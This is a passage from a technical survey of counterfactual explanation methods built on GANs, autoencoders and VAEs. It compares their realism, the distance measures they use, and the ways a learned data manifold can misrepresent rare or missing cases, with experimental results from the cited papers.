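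| Yes | Ordinary GAN | 0.69 | 4.50 | 152.0 | 0.013 |
| Yes | CounteRGAN | 0.80 | 3.95 | 79.5 | 0.013 |
| No | Plain search | 0.45 | 3.94 | 31.9 | 8.5 |
| No | Prototypes | 0.41 | 3.58 | 48.8 | 30.2 |
| No | CounteRGAN | 0.85 | 4.37 | 73.0 | 0.014 |

Speed is the clearest advantage, although these times exclude training the generator. The evidence on realism is weaker because it rests on reconstruction error. Real test digits had a mean error of 3.89 and random noise 11.99, and on this scale even the adversarial-looking results of the plain search scored close to real digits. The prototype method without gradients scored better than real digits. Nemirovsky and colleagues describe both versions of CounteRGAN as the most realistic, but without gradients it had the worst score of the three methods. Their sample images look convincing, so reconstruction error may be a poor measure of realism.

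Results on tabular data were mixed. On diabetes records, CounteRGAN with gradients raised the target probability by 0.33 on average, about twice as much as any other method. On COMPAS, a set of US criminal records used to predict reoffending, it raised the probability by only 0.07, compared with 0.38 for the plain search and 0.29 for the ordinary GAN.

### What the discriminator does not check

A discriminator receives x′ without x, so it can't distinguish a version of x from an unrelated real-looking input. Suppose the data contain a slanted 9, an upright 9, a slanted 4 and an upright 4. One generator turns each 9 into the 4 with the same slant, and another turns each 9 into the 4 with a different slant. Both produce the same two 4s, so their adversarial losses are identical, but only the first gives useful explanations. The convergence proof for CounteRGAN has the same limitation, because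 it determines the overall distribution of the counterfactuals but not which counterfactual goes with which original.

One COMPAS record described a 24-year-old man with three prior offences. The ordinary GAN turned him into a 47-year-old white woman with −1 prior offences. The negative count shows that an imperfectly trained GAN can produce impossible values. CounteRGAN, which penalises the size of the change, made him 30 years old with one prior offence.

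Singla and colleagues measured the effect of each loss by retraining their model for the age classifier with different weights:

| Training | FID | Same person |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 53.4 | 72.2% |
| No adversarial loss | 67.2 | 99.8% |
| Adversarial loss weighted 100 instead of 1 | 44.3 | 18.0% |
| Reconstruction and cycle losses weighted 10 instead of 100 | 65.7 | 88.8% |
| Reconstruction and cycle losses weighted 1 instead of 100 | 61.6 | 5.5% |
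| No reconstruction or cycle loss | 72.2 | 0.0% |

No counterfactual passed as the same person without the reconstruction and cycle losses. Removing the adversarial loss let nearly all of them pass but made the images less realistic. The pattern isn't smooth, since a weight of 10 preserved identity better than a weight of 100, so small differences between rows may be due to chance, but the differences at the extremes are too large for that.

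*Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) describes the same problem in an earlier method. That method's generator learned to make an image indistinguishable from random members of the other class, but it also changed features unrelated to the class.

A cycle loss is a common remedy. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) uses one to encourage changes only to attributes specific to the target class. But a cycle loss only requires that the generator can recover x from x′, and the generator that swaps the slants can do this perfectly by swapping them back. This is a reason to also penalize the distance between x and x′ directly, as that method does.

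It is easy to choose a distance that leaves x out. Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024), in *Neural Networks Decoded*, train a generator that encodes x, adds the target class to the code and decodes the result. Their loss is

L = (1 − λ) L_GAN + λ d(x′, x_nn)

where x_nn is the real instance of the target class nearest to x′. At λ = 0, only the adversarial loss counts, and x′ can be any input that passes for real. Raising λ pulls x′ towards known cases and leaves less room for new combinations of features. At λ = 1, a generator could reach zero loss by returning the same memorised training image every time.

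The weight therefore trades one kind of plausibility against another. Diallo and colleagues say that the loss keeps changes to the original small, but neither term contains the distance from x to x′. If x′ is an exact copy of a real 4, the second term is zero whether or not that 4 resembles the original digit. The encoder gives the generator information about x, but the loss does not reward the generator for using it. The paper reports neither the value of λ nor a test of its effect. Adding a third term would tie x′ to x:

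(1 − λ) L_GAN + λ d(x′, x_nn) + μ d(x, x′)

Someone then also has to choose μ. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) treats plausibility, the size of the change and the effect on the classifier as separate objectives. Optimising them together gives a range of compromises to choose from, so nobody has to fix the weights in advance.

A discriminator also does not rule out adversarial examples. *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), which also adds a generated difference to x, raises the concern that the classifier loss could produce them. The discriminator D is a neural network like the classifier f, and a generator that receives gradients from both may find a faint pattern that changes f's output but hardly affects D's.

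### Adversarial autoencoders

An adversarial autoencoder applies the discriminator to codes instead of images. The encoder and decoder learn to reproduce inputs, while the discriminator learns to tell the encoder's codes from random draws from a chosen distribution, such as a normal one. This adversarial training replaces the Kullback–Leibler term of a VAE. Because the discriminator receives only codes, it does not directly sharpen the decoder's output.

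Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, use such a model in a method called ABELE. It works with any image classifier, including random forests, because it only needs the predicted classes:

1. Encode x and generate many codes around E(x) with a genetic algorithm, so that some decode to images in the original class and others to images in different classes.
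2. Discard codes that the discriminator scores below 0.5, decode the rest and label the images with f.
3. Train a decision tree to predict these labels from the codes.
4. Read off the rule that applies to x and the rules for other classes that break the fewest of its conditions.
5. Generate new codes that satisfy these rules and decode them.

The user sees several images with the original predicted class and several with a different one. For one image of a 9, the examples showed that the classifier still predicted a 9 as long as the top of the loop was closed, and switched to a 4 when the top had a gap. The second step also gives some protection against the stray codes that cause problems in other latent searches.

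The reconstructions were rough. The autoencoder compressed each MNIST digit to only four numbers and was trained on 8,000 digits. Its root mean square error on test digits was 43.64, or about 17% of the full range if pixels run from 0 to 255. Some of the difference between x and a generated example is therefore reconstruction error, unrelated to the classifier.

Guidotti and colleagues compared the decision tree with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input. The tree matched the random forests' predictions more closely than LIME did, but LIME was slightly better for neural networks. They also trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on only the generated images. With up to four examples, this worked better than training on real images chosen by two standard selection methods, but the advantage disappeared with more examples. They did not test the explanations with people. *Exemplars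 and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023) later applied ABELE to skin lesion classification.

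## Distance to the original and what Euclidean distance misses

Reconstruction errors and discriminators only test whether a counterfactual x′ looks like real data, so most methods also measure its distance from the original x to check that it is still a version of x. The common choices are Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences) and L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences).

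### Two meanings of reconstruction loss

Papers use "reconstruction loss" for two different quantities. One is the reconstruction error ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖, a proxy for distance from the data. Balasubramanian and colleagues use the term this way for the penalty in the Contrastive Explanations Method. The other is ‖x − G(z′)‖, the distance from the original to a counterfactual decoded from the code z′. They share a name because a latent search starts at z′ = E(x), where the second quantity equals the autoencoder's error on x. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) still calls the decoder's output "the reconstruction" after the search has changed it.

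Reconstruction error can be low when the distance to the original is large, and vice versa. If the original is a 9, a neat 7 in someone else's handwriting has a low reconstruction error but is far from the original. Adding a small scribble in the corner of the 9 keeps the image close to the original but may give it a high reconstruction error. In a latent search, reconstruction error also provides little information, because G(z′) is already a decoder output and a good autoencoder reproduces it almost exactly.

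*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) avoids the confusion by using separate names. Its "proximity" is the L1 distance from x to x′, and its "closeness" is the average distance from x′ to its k nearest neighbours in the training data.

Distance to the original captures the total change over all features. It is cheap, since it takes one subtraction per feature and no extra network, and it is differentiable. With J as the decoder's Jacobian, the gradient that a latent search needs is

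∇_z ‖x − G(z)‖² = −2 Jᵀ(x − G(z))

### What pixel distance misses

Take a black image of 28 × 28 pixels with a white vertical bar, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Black is 0 and white is 1.

| Change | Euclidean distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of ±0.05 on every pixel | √(784 × 0.05²) = 1.40 | 39.2 |
| Erasing five pixels of the bar | √5 = 2.24 | 5 |
| Erasing the whole bar | √20 = 4.47 | 20 |
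| Shifting the bar by one pixel | √40 = 6.32 | 40 |
| Shifting the bar by ten pixels | √40 = 6.32 | 40 |

Euclidean distance ranks a gap of five pixels as a smaller change than a shift of one pixel, although most people would say that the gap changes the picture's shape and the shift leaves the picture the same. It ranks the noise, which has no meaning, as the smallest change, and it even puts an empty image closer to the original than the shifted bar. The shift changes 40 pixels because 20 go dark and 20 light up, and the distance does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. A shift of ten pixels therefore counts as no larger than a shift of one.

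L1 distance deals better with the noise, because it doesn't shrink small changes by squaring them. It still ranks both shifts last.

In *Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders*, Doersch (2016) compared a handwritten 2 with a badly formed image that hardly resembled a 2, and with a copy of the original moved half a pixel down and to the right. The squared distance was 0.0387 for the bad image and 0.2693 for the copy, about seven times as large. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) makes the same point with an image of stripes. A plain grey image has half the Euclidean error of a copy of the stripes shifted by one stripe width.

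Many meaningful changes in counterfactual images move edges. A smile shifts the outline of the mouth and cheeks, which produces a large pixel distance, while adversarial noise produces a small one. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that pixel distances favour tiny, adversarial-looking changes over realistic ones.

### Distances for tables

For tabular data, researchers first rescale the features so that the choice of units doesn't determine the distance. A common method maps the lowest value of each feature to 0 and the highest to 1, but then a single extreme value can set the scale. If one person in the data earns £10 million, a rise from £30,000 to £45,000 becomes a change of only about 0.0015.

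The median absolute deviation, which Wachter and colleagues recommended, hardly reacts to one extreme case. But if more than half of the people have the same value for a feature, for example no missed payments, the deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. Someone then has to choose another scale for that feature.

*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* scales numerical features to between 0 and 1 and allows weights such as the inverse of the median absolute deviation. It then uses a cosine distance, which depends on the proportions between the values, not their overall size. If an applicant's scaled income and savings are 0.2 and 0.3, and the counterfactual doubles them to 0.4 and 0.6, the distance is zero.

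Categorical features need separate treatment. The usual encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. Changing a job from nurse to electrician alters two columns by 1 each, for a Euclidean distance of √2. This is larger than the distance between the lowest and highest incomes in the data, which is 1 after scaling. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods, uses Euclidean distance for numerical features and Hamming distance, which counts how many features differ, for categorical ones. It weights the two parts by the number of features of each kind. The job change then counts as one difference, but so does every other job change, however similar the jobs are.

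Correlated features cause another problem. If a table lists both monthly and annual income, a pay rise counts twice. Euclidean distance also ignores whether features change in a combination that is normal in the data. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

d(x, x′)² = (x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose income and savings each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.03, while raising income by 1 and lowering savings by 1 has a distance of about 4.47. The Euclidean distance is 1.41 in both cases. However, a single covariance matrix describes only straight-line relationships across the whole data set, and it does not suit categories.

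Dembinsky and colleagues report that the choice of distance significantly affects the results, and list several more options, including distances measured in percentiles. However, *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that standard benchmarks mostly use Euclidean, L1 or Gower distance (an average over features that handles both numbers and categories). A method that optimises a distance better suited to its data is therefore likely to score poorly on them.

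### The autoencoder's own error

When x′ comes from a decoder, the distance to the original also includes whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Adding and subtracting G(E(x)) separates the two parts:

x − G(z′) = [x − G(E(x))] + [G(E(x)) − G(z′)]

The first bracket is the residual, which exists before the search begins, and the second is the change the search made. The same split applies to GAN inversion, and it shows how misleading a distance can be.

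Suppose the residual has length 5, the change has length 2, and the two are orthogonal. The squared distance is then 25 + 4 = 29, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error accounts for 25/29, or 86%, of it. Doubling the change to 4 raises the distance only from 5.4 to 6.4, so a method could make twice as large a change as another and look just 19% worse. If the two parts aren't orthogonal, the same change of length 2 can produce any distance from 3 to 7, depending on whether it cancels the residual or adds to it.

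Orthogonality is a reasonable assumption when the encoder returns the code whose output is closest to x. At that code the gradient −2 Jᵀ(x − G(z)) is zero, so the residual is perpendicular to every direction in which the decoder's output can move. The distance term then has no effect on the first step of the search. If the encoder returns a slightly worse code, the gradient isn't zero, and the distance term moves the code towards one that reproduces x better. Part of the second bracket then comes from correcting the encoder's error, not from the classifier.

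One remedy is to measure the distance from the reconstruction, ‖G(E(x)) − G(z′)‖. This distance is 2 in the example and 0 at the start of the search, as it should be. However, as with GAN inversion, it is useful only if the classifier treats G(E(x)) like x. It also leaves out every detail that the autoencoder lost.

Another remedy adds the residual back to the result:

x′ = G(z′) + [x − G(E(x))]

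Now x′ − x equals G(z′) − G(E(x)), so the distance measures only the change, and with no change the formula returns x exactly. This works well for small changes, but for larger ones the residual no longer fits the new image. Suppose an autoencoder blurs the white bar, so that the bar's own column has a value of 0.6 and the columns on either side have 0.2. The residual is then 0.4 in the middle and −0.2 at the sides. If the search moves the bar three columns to the right, adding the residual back leaves a faint copy of the old bar at 40% brightness, with impossible negative values on both sides.

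The sum is also not a decoder output, so it may lie off the learned manifold. The classifier has to evaluate the sum, not just G(z′), because restoring the lost details may restore the old decision.

### Perceptual distances

Perceptual distances, such as LPIPS in StylEx's training loss, compare features like edges and textures instead of pixels. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) trained a VAE this way in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*. They replaced its pixel error with the difference between features from a GAN's discriminator, partly so that a small shift in the image would no longer count as a large error.

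The most widely used perceptual distance is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It runs both images through a network that usually comes from photo classification and compares the activations in several layers:

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗₚ(x) − ŷₗₚ(x′))‖²

Here ŷₗₚ is the list of activations in layer l at position p, scaled to length 1, and Nₗ is the number of positions in the layer. The weights wₗ scale each kind of feature separately, and ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. In the standard version, only these weights are fitted to human judgments, and the network stays fixed.

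Zhang and colleagues showed crowd workers small image patches with two distorted copies each and asked which copy was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 answers. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Euclidean distance matched people's choices 63.2% of the time. Three classification networks, with their weights unadjusted, reached 67.0% to 68.9%, so the best of them made up about half the difference between Euclidean distance and human agreement. Networks with random weights did little better than the older measures, which suggests that training matters as well as network design.

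These numbers are good evidence about blur, noise, compression and similar distortions, but weaker evidence about counterfactuals, which change the content of an image. Zhang and colleagues used patches of 64 × 64 pixels so that people would judge low-level similarity. They also note that similarity depends on context, since a red circle resembles a red square in color and a blue circle in shape. LPIPS can't determine whether a face with a new smile is closer to the original than the same face with different hair, because nobody asked people to make that kind of comparison.

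LPIPS is also sensitive to small shifts. For *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) showed 30 people pairs of images in which one might have moved sideways. People judged the pair to be the same in 80.7% of responses after a one-pixel shift, and in 93.3% when there was no shift. The researchers then shifted distorted copies by one pixel and counted how often each measure reversed its ranking of which of two copies was closer to the original. On images 64 pixels wide, the ranking reversed in 12.3% of cases with Euclidean distance and 6.8% with LPIPS. On images 256 pixels wide, the figures were 3.6% and 2.8%, so LPIPS was hardly better. Ghildyal and Liu reduced the 2.8% to below 1% by smoothing the features inside the network.

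A better classifier doesn't necessarily provide a better distance measure. Zhang and colleagues found that features that were good for classification also tended to match human judgments. But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work in which the relationship was sometimes negative, and proposes a measure that needs no deep network.

Recent papers tend to report several distances. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) counts a counterfactual as successful if it changes the prediction and stays within a chosen distance of the original. It repeats this test with L1, Euclidean distance, LPIPS and SSIM, an older measure of structural similarity. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) includes among its measures the number of attributes that changed,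 such as hair colour or glasses. This count is closer to what a viewer cares about but covers only attributes that someone has labelled.

### Distances between codes and along the manifold

Another option is to measure the distance between codes, ‖E(x) − z′‖, as C-CHVAE does. This distance contains no residual, and a code has far fewer numbers than an image. Shifting the bar could change the code only slightly if the decoder has learned to move bars.

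Euclidean distance between codes doesn't account for the decoder stretching some steps more than others. On the parabola G(z) = (z, z²), going from z = 0 to z = 1 moves the output by 1.4, while going from z = 3 to z = 4 moves it by 7.1. The scale of the code is also partly arbitrary. If one coordinate is multiplied by ten and the decoder divides it by ten, the outputs stay the same but the distances between codes change. Some coordinates may not affect the output at all, yet moving along them still adds to the distance.

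A Riemannian distance corrects for this by measuring how far the output moves. For a small step dz, the output moves by J dz, whose length is √(dzᵀ JᵀJ dz). Adding up these lengths along a path of codes z(t) gives

length = ∫ √(ż(t)ᵀ JᵀJ ż(t)) dt

where ż(t) is the speed and direction of the code. The distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them, called a geodesic. On the parabola, the points (−2, 4) and (2, 4) are 4 apart in a straight line, but the line passes through space with no data. Along the curve the distance is about 9.3.

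When the bar slides sideways, each pixel of movement adds √40 to this distance, so a ten-pixel shift now has a length of 63.2 and is no longer the same length as a one-pixel shift. But a one-pixel shift still has a length of 6.32, more than the 4.47 for fading out the whole bar, because JᵀJ measures movement by the change in pixel values.

Pegios and colleagues correct latent steps using this measure and the decoder's uncertainty, without computing whole geodesics. On census records, the corrected steps also brought counterfactuals closer to the originals, with an average L1 distance of 1.80 after 150 steps, compared with 3.65 for ordinary latent steps.

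Their second version replaces pixels with the classifier's last hidden layer h and measures how far h(x) moves. Kaden, Reuss and Villmann (2026), in *Geometric-analytical Generation of Counterfactuals for Prototype-based Classifiers*, argue more generally that a counterfactual should explain the limits of a model, so its distance should be consistent with the dissimilarity the model uses. An adversarial change looks small to people but is often large by the model's internal measure. Their classifiers assign an input to the class of the nearest prototype, so the boundary between two prototypes is flat, and the closest point on it is the perpendicular projection of x.

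In a deep network, this approach stops adversarial noise from looking cheap, but it need not make noise look more expensive than a real change. If the classifier decides by the sign of w·h(x), any counterfactual must satisfy

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≥ |w·h(x)| / ‖w‖

This minimum is the same for noise and for a new smile, so the two can be equally close under a distance based on h. On the census records, the classifier-based version gave an average L1 distance of 1.83, practically the same as the pixel-based version.

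Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, instead take features from a separate network made robust by adversarial training, on the grounds that noise changes such features less. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), works on a chain of codes z₀, …, z_T:

1. Encode x as z₀ and an arbitrary real image of the target class as z_T, with other codes in between.
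2. Keep both ends fixed and adjust the codes in between to minimise the sum of squared differences in robust features between neighbouring images. This approximates a geodesic.
3. Release z_T and add the classification loss, with a weight that grows over time.
4. At regular intervals, find the point on the path that is closest to x among those already in the target class, make it the new end, and continue.

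PCG's last step pulls the counterfactual back towards the original, while most other searches start at the original and move away. The researchers compared PCG with four latent searches on photographs of animals, using a StyleGAN2 generator for all of them. Lower values are better.

| Method | Euclidean distance in pixels | Distance in standard features | Distance in robust features | LPIPS | Robust LPIPS |
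|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.70 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Latent steps without a distance term | 1.49 | 1.60 | 2.90 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Riemannian steps, pixels | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Riemannian steps, classifier features | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.75 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| PCG | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

REVISE stays closest to the original in pixel distance, which it minimises, but does badly on every other distance. Zaher and colleagues judged all of its results in their sample images to be adversarial examples. The same pattern appeared on faces and plant leaves. LPIPS was also somewhat misleading. The pixel-based Riemannian steps scored much better than REVISE on LPIPS, but about the same on its robust version.

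PCG does better when distance is measured in robust features partly because it minimises a distance of this type. The researchers used a different robust network for scoring, which makes the result more convincing. PCG also starts from a real member of the target class, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the distance rather than the starting point. In a separate test with the same two endpoints for every distance, only the robust features gave smooth transitions without odd blends, although the researchers judged this by eye.

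A robust distance still relies on another network's idea of similarity, and Reznik's experiment found that robust classifiers don't categorize images as people do.

### DiVE

Rodríguez and colleagues raised a different objection, that searching only for the closest plausible counterfactual often gives trivial answers. To change a smile classifier's output to "smiling", for example, such a search adds a smile. A developer would learn more from finding out that a different hair colour also changes the decision. Their method, Diverse Valuable Explanations (DiVE), searches for several counterfactuals at once and is designed to avoid the obvious one.

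DiVE uses a VAE with a code of 128 numbers. The VAE's training encourages each number to control a separate attribute, and it compares images by the features of another network and not by pixels. For each image, the search looks for n changes εᵢ to the code, with x′ᵢ = G(E(x) + εᵢ), by minimising

Σᵢ ℓ(f(x′ᵢ), y′) + λ Σᵢ (‖x − x′ᵢ‖₁ + γ‖εᵢ‖₁) + α · L_div

The proximity loss in the middle combines two of the distances above. Its first term, ‖x − x′‖₁, keeps the image's pixels close to those of the original. Its second term, γ‖ε‖₁, favours changing only a few numbers in the code, and so only a few attributes if each number controls one. The residual affects only the first term, because the second measures the change from the original's own code. The last part, L_div, is the square root of the sum of the squared cosines between the different εᵢ. It is zero when they are all perpendicular, so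 it discourages several versions of the same explanation.

Being different from one another doesn't prevent the explanations from being trivial, since several of the 128 numbers may affect a smile. DiVE therefore estimates how strongly each number influences the classifier. For a classifier with two classes, the estimate for number k is the average of

(∂f/∂zₖ)² / (f(1 − f))

which is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. The most influential numbers probably control the attribute that the classifier is meant to detect. One version of DiVE uses this ranking to keep some of the search away from them. Another uses the whole matrix to group numbers that affect the classifier together, and allows each explanation to change only one group.

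Rodríguez and colleagues checked proximity in three ways on CelebA faces. They used FID, and a face-recognition network to test whether each original's closest counterfactual was its own and whether the two passed as the same person. The results for the smile classifier were:

| Method | FID (lower is better) | Closest to its own original | Same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| xGEMs | 106.3 | 88.2% | 0.0% |
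| xGEMs with DiVE's network design | 66.9 | 99.8% | 91.2% |
| Progressive Exaggeration | 35.8 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| DiVE | 29.4 | 98.7% | 97.3% |

For the original xGEMs, the result depended heavily on the check. Its counterfactuals were usually closer to their own originals than other counterfactuals were, but none passed as the same person. FID doesn't measure proximity, because it compares two sets of images without pairing them, so a method that replaced every face with a different real face could score very well. FID does show the value of the perceptual training loss, since DiVE's score worsened from 29.4 to 55.9 when the VAE was trained on pixel errors.

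To measure triviality, the researchers used a second face network as an oracle. They counted a counterfactual as non-trivial if f's decision changed but the oracle's did not, for example if f now classified the face as smiling and the oracle still did not. For a classifier of young and old faces, the share of non-trivial counterfactuals was 5.1% for Progressive Exaggeration, 18.6% for the improved xGEMs, 43.5% for DiVE, and 51.1% for DiVE with grouping. Avoiding the most influential numbers without grouping didn't help here (43.0%).

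This test rewards disagreement between the two networks, whereas the oracle score that Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed treats agreement as a sign of quality. A close adversarial example that fools only f would count as an ideal non-trivial explanation. The test is therefore meaningful only if the decoder rules out adversarial changes, and the PCG experiments suggest that a powerful decoder may not.

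The researchers also showed 20 people counterfactuals for a range of CelebA attributes and asked whether the attribute was present in each. By their answers, 38.4% of the counterfactuals from the improved xGEMs were non-trivial, compared with 38.7% from DiVE and 41.9% from DiVE with grouping. The advantage over xGEMs was much smaller than in the age test, though the percentages aren't directly comparable because the attributes differed. For the DiVE variants, the correlation between people's answers and the oracle's predictions was statistically significant but weak, at 0.17 to 0.25.

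DiVE's VAE doesn't have to be trained on the same data as the classifier. In one test, the researchers trained it on 32 printed characters and used it to explain a classifier of 16 others, and DiVE still found non-trivial explanations. The method depends more on whether the numbers in the code control separate attributes. If one number controls both smiling and hair colour, the sparsity term can't separate them, and a search that avoids the smile will also miss the hair colour. Even with perfect separation, DiVE returns only one explanation per group, so it can miss a bias that shares a group with a stronger one.

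## Where the learned manifold departs from the data

The searches above use a decoder's outputs as a stand-in for real data, and precision and recall measure how good a stand-in they are. Precision is the share of generated inputs that could be real. If it is low, the search can return an input that never occurs. Recall is the share of real inputs that the decoder could generate, so a decoder with low recall may be unable to produce the best counterfactual.

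### Small and rare features

An autoencoder trained on squared error uses its code for whatever lowers the error most, and encoding a small feature lowers it very little. Suppose each X-ray in a set has 100 × 100 pixels, and 1% of the X-rays show a nodule that brightens nine pixels by 0.5. Ignoring nodules adds 9 × 0.5² = 2.25 to the squared error of those X-rays, or 0.0225 per image on average over the whole set. If exposure also varies, typically shifting every pixel by 0.02, ignoring it adds 10,000 × 0.02² = 4 per image, about 178 times as much. If the code has room for only one of the two, it will record the exposure.

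A VAE may fail to encode the nodule even when its code is large enough to include it, because the Kullback–Leibler term adds a penalty for every number the code uses. In a linear VAE with the loss given earlier, using a number lowers the total loss only if the data's variance in the corresponding direction is greater than β/2. With β = 1 the threshold is 0.5, while the nodules' variance is about 0.022.

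Suppose a classifier detects nodules correctly, and someone wants to know why it flagged a particular X-ray. The reconstruction G(E(x)) has no nodule, so the classifier classifies it as healthy before the search begins, and the whole explanation is reconstruction error, as with the glasses lost in GAN inversion. The decoder also can't add a nodule to a healthy X-ray, so a search in that direction either fails or finds some unrelated change that happens to alter the output. This happened in StylEx's retina experiment, where the generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy retinas.

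Small data sets make the problem worse. Artelt and Hammer warn that it is hard to build a good, stable autoencoder with very little data, especially a deep one. If 1% of the X-rays in a set of 200 show a nodule, the autoencoder has only two examples, which is hardly enough to learn what nodules look like.

One repair is to penalise the autoencoder for losing details that the explained model uses. In *CF-OPT*, Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues (2024) explain systems in which a network φ predicts costs and a solver then picks the lowest-cost option, such as the shortest path across a game map. They found that the costs predicted from a VAE's reconstruction G(z) could be quite far from those predicted from the original x, which can change the chosen path before the search for a counterfactual begins. They therefore add α‖φ(x) − φ(G(z))‖² to the VAE's training loss. StylEx's classifier loss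 has the same purpose. The drawback, as with LAPACE, is that each explained model may need its own VAE.

### Missing kinds of case

GANs can leave out whole kinds of object. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) took 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images, used a segmentation network to assign each pixel to one of 336 object classes, and compared how much area each class covered. A GAN trained on photographs of churches generated too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms generated too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps. StyleGAN came much closer to the real bedrooms. The distance between its statistics and those of the real images was 22.6, compared with 85.2 and 428.4 for two older GANs, but it still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

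The researchers also examined individual objects by searching for the generator's closest match to a real photograph. This search, called inversion, often fails on a generator with 15 layers, so a missing person could mean only that the search went wrong. They therefore inverted only the later layers. The full generator can't produce anything that its later layers can't, so if an object is missing from this easier reconstruction, the whole GAN can't produce it. The method recovered the GAN's own images almost perfectly, which suggests that it worked. On real photographs, the GAN left out large human figures entirely rather than drawing them badly. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, repeats this finding.

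The training objective helps explain the omissions. The generator's loss is an average over its own outputs, so a real input it never produces adds no term. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) points to the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_G(x)/p(x)) over generated inputs, as one likely factor. A generator that omits 1% of the data and reproduces the rest perfectly has a divergence of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. If it covers all the data but places 1% of its outputs where real data never occur, the divergence is infinite. The same paper cites a proof that a discriminator of realistic size can't, in general, detect missing kinds of data.

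The omissions may extend beyond rare objects. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) tested how well GANs could reconstruct 50,000 randomly chosen training images. An ordinary GAN reconstructed most of them poorly throughout training. The paper's GAN, which conditions on groups of similar images, reconstructed them better.

Applicants lose out when the generator omits their realistic alternatives. Suppose 2% of approved borrowers are self-employed, with irregular incomes and large savings, and the generator has left them out. For a rejected self-employed applicant, the nearest real approved cases are probably other self-employed people with more savings. The search can't produce such a person, so it returns a salaried borrower, and the applicant learns that they would have been approved with a different job. If the method instead reports that no counterfactual is consistent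 with the data, that only means that the model hasn't learned one. An average plausibility score would hardly reflect these failures, because 98% of approved borrowers are salaried. Measuring plausibility separately for each group would be more likely to reveal them.

### Bridges between classes

VAEs are less likely than GANs to leave out parts of the data, because their loss includes every training input, but they often generate points in the gaps between separate groups of data. GANs can do this too.

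Suppose real inputs take only two values, −1 for one class and +1 for the other. A generator draws z from a standard normal distribution and outputs kz, cut off at −1 and +1. The usual neural networks compute continuous functions, and a continuous function that takes the values −1 and +1 also takes every value in between. The generator therefore produces some inputs that never occur. Their share is

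P(|z| < 1/k) = 2Φ(1/k) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is 68% for k = 1, 8% for k = 10 and 0.8% for k = 100. A theorem in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) implies that no generator with a maximum slope of k can do better if it produces both classes equally often.

The classifier f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−5x)) gives the second class a probability of 0.7% at −1 and 99.3% at +1. A latent search for a counterfactual to −1 starts at z = −1/k and increases z in small steps. If it stops at a probability of 0.5, it returns x′ = 0, halfway along the bridge. Requiring 95% moves the result to 0.59, and requiring 99% moves it to 0.92. A classifier ten times as steep reaches 99% at 0.09. The data hardly constrain this steepness, since both classifiers classify every real input correctly.

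A steeper generator produces fewer random samples on the bridge, but this doesn't help the search. With k = 100, fewer than one random output in 100 lies on the bridge, yet every search that moves in small steps and stops at 0.5 ends there. A generator can therefore score very well on sample quality and still give implausible counterfactuals. A distance term worsens the problem because it rewards stopping early. The thin layers of unrealistic images that Theobald and colleagues found between digits in a VAE's latent space appear to be the same kind of bridge in more dimensions.

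Some methods stop near the classifier's decision boundary by design. *Counterfactual Explanation via Search in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space* (2023) moves the latent code in a straight line towards the mean of the target class until the decoded input crosses the boundary. *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (2024) lets the user choose how far past the boundary to go, where a setting of zero gives both classes equal probability. Going further can move the result out of the region between classes where data is sparse, but it requires a larger change to the input.

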